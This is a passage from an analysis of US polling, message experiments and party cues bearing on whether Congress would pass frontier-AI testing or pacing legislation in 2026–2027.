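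Slowing AI down divides Republicans more. In the CBS poll, 41% of them wanted companies to slow or stop development, well below the share who told other pollsters that AI was moving too fast. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting American companies to hold back. The wording again makes a large difference. Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults in late September whether companies should slow or stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% said yes. CBS didn't mention evaluation and got 55% overall. Quinnipiac published no party figures for this question, but the result suggests that sponsors of a waiting period would do better to describe it as time for safety tests than as a speed limit.

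Mentioning China seems to have the opposite effect. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Republicans chose safety by four to one in the September poll, which set it against "innovation" and did not mention China. MAGA voters are only part of the party, so some of the difference may come from who answered. But the China argument still looks like a greater threat to pacing than the hoax posts do. It is less persuasive to the general public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control was a highly important task for the government, while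 slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

According to Hashim and colleagues, Transformer's poll for the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. This gives presidential candidates a reason to support one, but it puts little pressure on a Republican senator voting in 2027, because the national result could come almost entirely from Democrats and independents and the next president doesn't take office until January 2029.

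Polls on the separate question of state authority have found opposition to preemption. In a poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group that opposes preemption, respondents opposed a bill to stop states from regulating AI by 52% to 35%, but Republicans opposed it by only 47% to 41%. The conservative Institute for Family Studies (2026) describes "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption in three surveys it ran in 2025, each of 1,000 to 2,000 voters. Both groups ran their polls when Congress was offering little in return for preemption. The results explain why governors could safely fight the moratorium, but they don't show that voters would punish a senator for overriding three state audit laws as part of a strong federal one.

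### How much AI mattered in November

Voters can tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast and still vote entirely on food prices. Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the midterm campaign. Ipsos found a simpler explanation for the Republican defeat in public dissatisfaction with the economy. Days after the election, only 25% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the economy and 19% of his handling of inflation. Fewer than half of Republicans approved of his handling of inflation.

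Data centres did influence voters. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them, and that 70% of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed building one in their area. Sanders called the ballot results "an unmistakable message" to Congress. But a senator could respond with a law on electricity bills without regulating frontier research.

The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts support guardrails and 8% want no regulation. In a campaign where few candidates emphasized AI, most voters would not hear how their member voted on a frontier bill. If they were likely to hear, these results would be a strong warning to a member who planned to vote against it.

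### Experiments on messages

Researchers can test whether a message changes people's minds by running an experiment, in which they decide who sees which message and compare the results directly. Polls cannot show this, because the people who hear a message differ from those who don't.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran a larger preregistered trial, with its method and analysis fixed in advance, to measure how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, cites the trial when discussing why warnings of extinction have failed to resonate.

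Existential risk did poorly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which is evidence against using Sanders's survival message to start a mass campaign. It is weaker evidence against his case in Congress, because people who find extinction too remote or too unpleasant to act on may still want senators to prevent it. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

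The order of the arguments may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. The most persuasive sequence for all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face attack and then to catastrophe. This is useful to speechwriters, but the evidence is fairly weak because focus groups are small and people's reactions may not last until an election.

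Optimistic messages can change opinions too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Reading about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The abstract gives the direction but not the size of these effects, and the experiment concerned pollution rather than catastrophe. But Trump's talk of AI as the greatest economic engine in history is similarly optimistic, and it might weaken support for a law more than his denials of danger do.

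The messenger may matter too. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compared statements by Pope Leo XIV, Hawley and the investor Marc Andreessen, and voters agreed more strongly with the pope and Hawley than with Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the poll cannot show whether voters were responding to who spoke or what was said.

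### Experiments on party cues

The partisan-marker hypothesis depends on people following their leaders, and there is good evidence that Trump's supporters do. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomised experiment on his endorsements by Politico and the polling firm Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed. On some measures, his backing had more than twice the effect of endorsements from other Republican lawmakers, and endorsements from Democrats hardly moved his supporters. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him.

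The experiment was not about AI, and people may follow Trump less readily on a subject where they already distrust the companies. If the result does carry over, Sanders's speeches will win over almost no Trump supporters, and a brief endorsement from Trump could do more for a frontier bill than months of warnings. But his support might also turn some Democratic voters against a good bill.

A December 2025 poll by Demand Progress gives weak evidence of that reaction. In it, 57% of Democrats opposed blocking state AI laws. When the pollsters added that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, 71% of Democrats said their leaders should oppose it. The same people answered both questions, so this was not an experiment, and the second question asked about party leaders instead of respondents' own views. The 14-point difference is therefore only a rough upper estimate of the effect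 of Trump's name, and it could come entirely from the change of question.

### From voters' opinions to senators' votes

None of these polls or experiments measured how a member of Congress would vote. Voters can answer each question separately and without consequences, but a senator has to accept or reject a whole bill and consider how it will affect donors, the president and the next primary. The 54% of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast may also include few of the people who would make it an issue in a primary.

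Members' actions after the September warnings are more direct evidence. Solender reports that within about a week of Anthropic and OpenAI employees speaking publicly about existential risk, Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam announced a House caucus whose aims include a federal AI framework. The warnings also revived interest in older bipartisan bills, including Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's "kill switch" bill. The agenda hypothesis predicts this kind of response. But members risk very little by joining a caucus or sponsoring a bill, and no floor vote has tested anyone's support.

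Surveys of officials suggest a similar limit. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared local policymakers' answers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans consistently supported government regulation less than Democrats did, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans supported it. These were general opinions, given before Trump returned to office and took up the subject. Moran came closer to the choice Congress will face in a recent essay for Transformer's 2028 series, where he argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. A member of Congress who shares that view could vote for audits and emergency powers but would have trouble voting for a 75-day wait.

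Alarm therefore seems to help a testing bill more than a pacing bill. A modest shift among a few Republicans could matter a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose all 56 Democrats support a bill and eight Republicans might join them, each with a 40% chance of voting to end debate. If the eight decide independently, the chance that at least four vote yes, bringing the total to the required 60, is about 41%. That rises to 83% if a serious incident raises each senator's chance to 60%, and falls to 6% if Trump attacks the bill and each senator's chance drops to 20%.

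Senators watch one another, so they would be more likely to shift together than the example assumes. The first few Republican sponsors are especially valuable because each makes it safer for the next to join. Sponsors of a federal floor would do better to have Hawley or Celeste Maloy promote it publicly than Sanders, and to talk first about children, jobs and the Hugging Face attack. They would also need to keep Trump from calling their bill a slowdown, which will be hard if it contains a waiting period.
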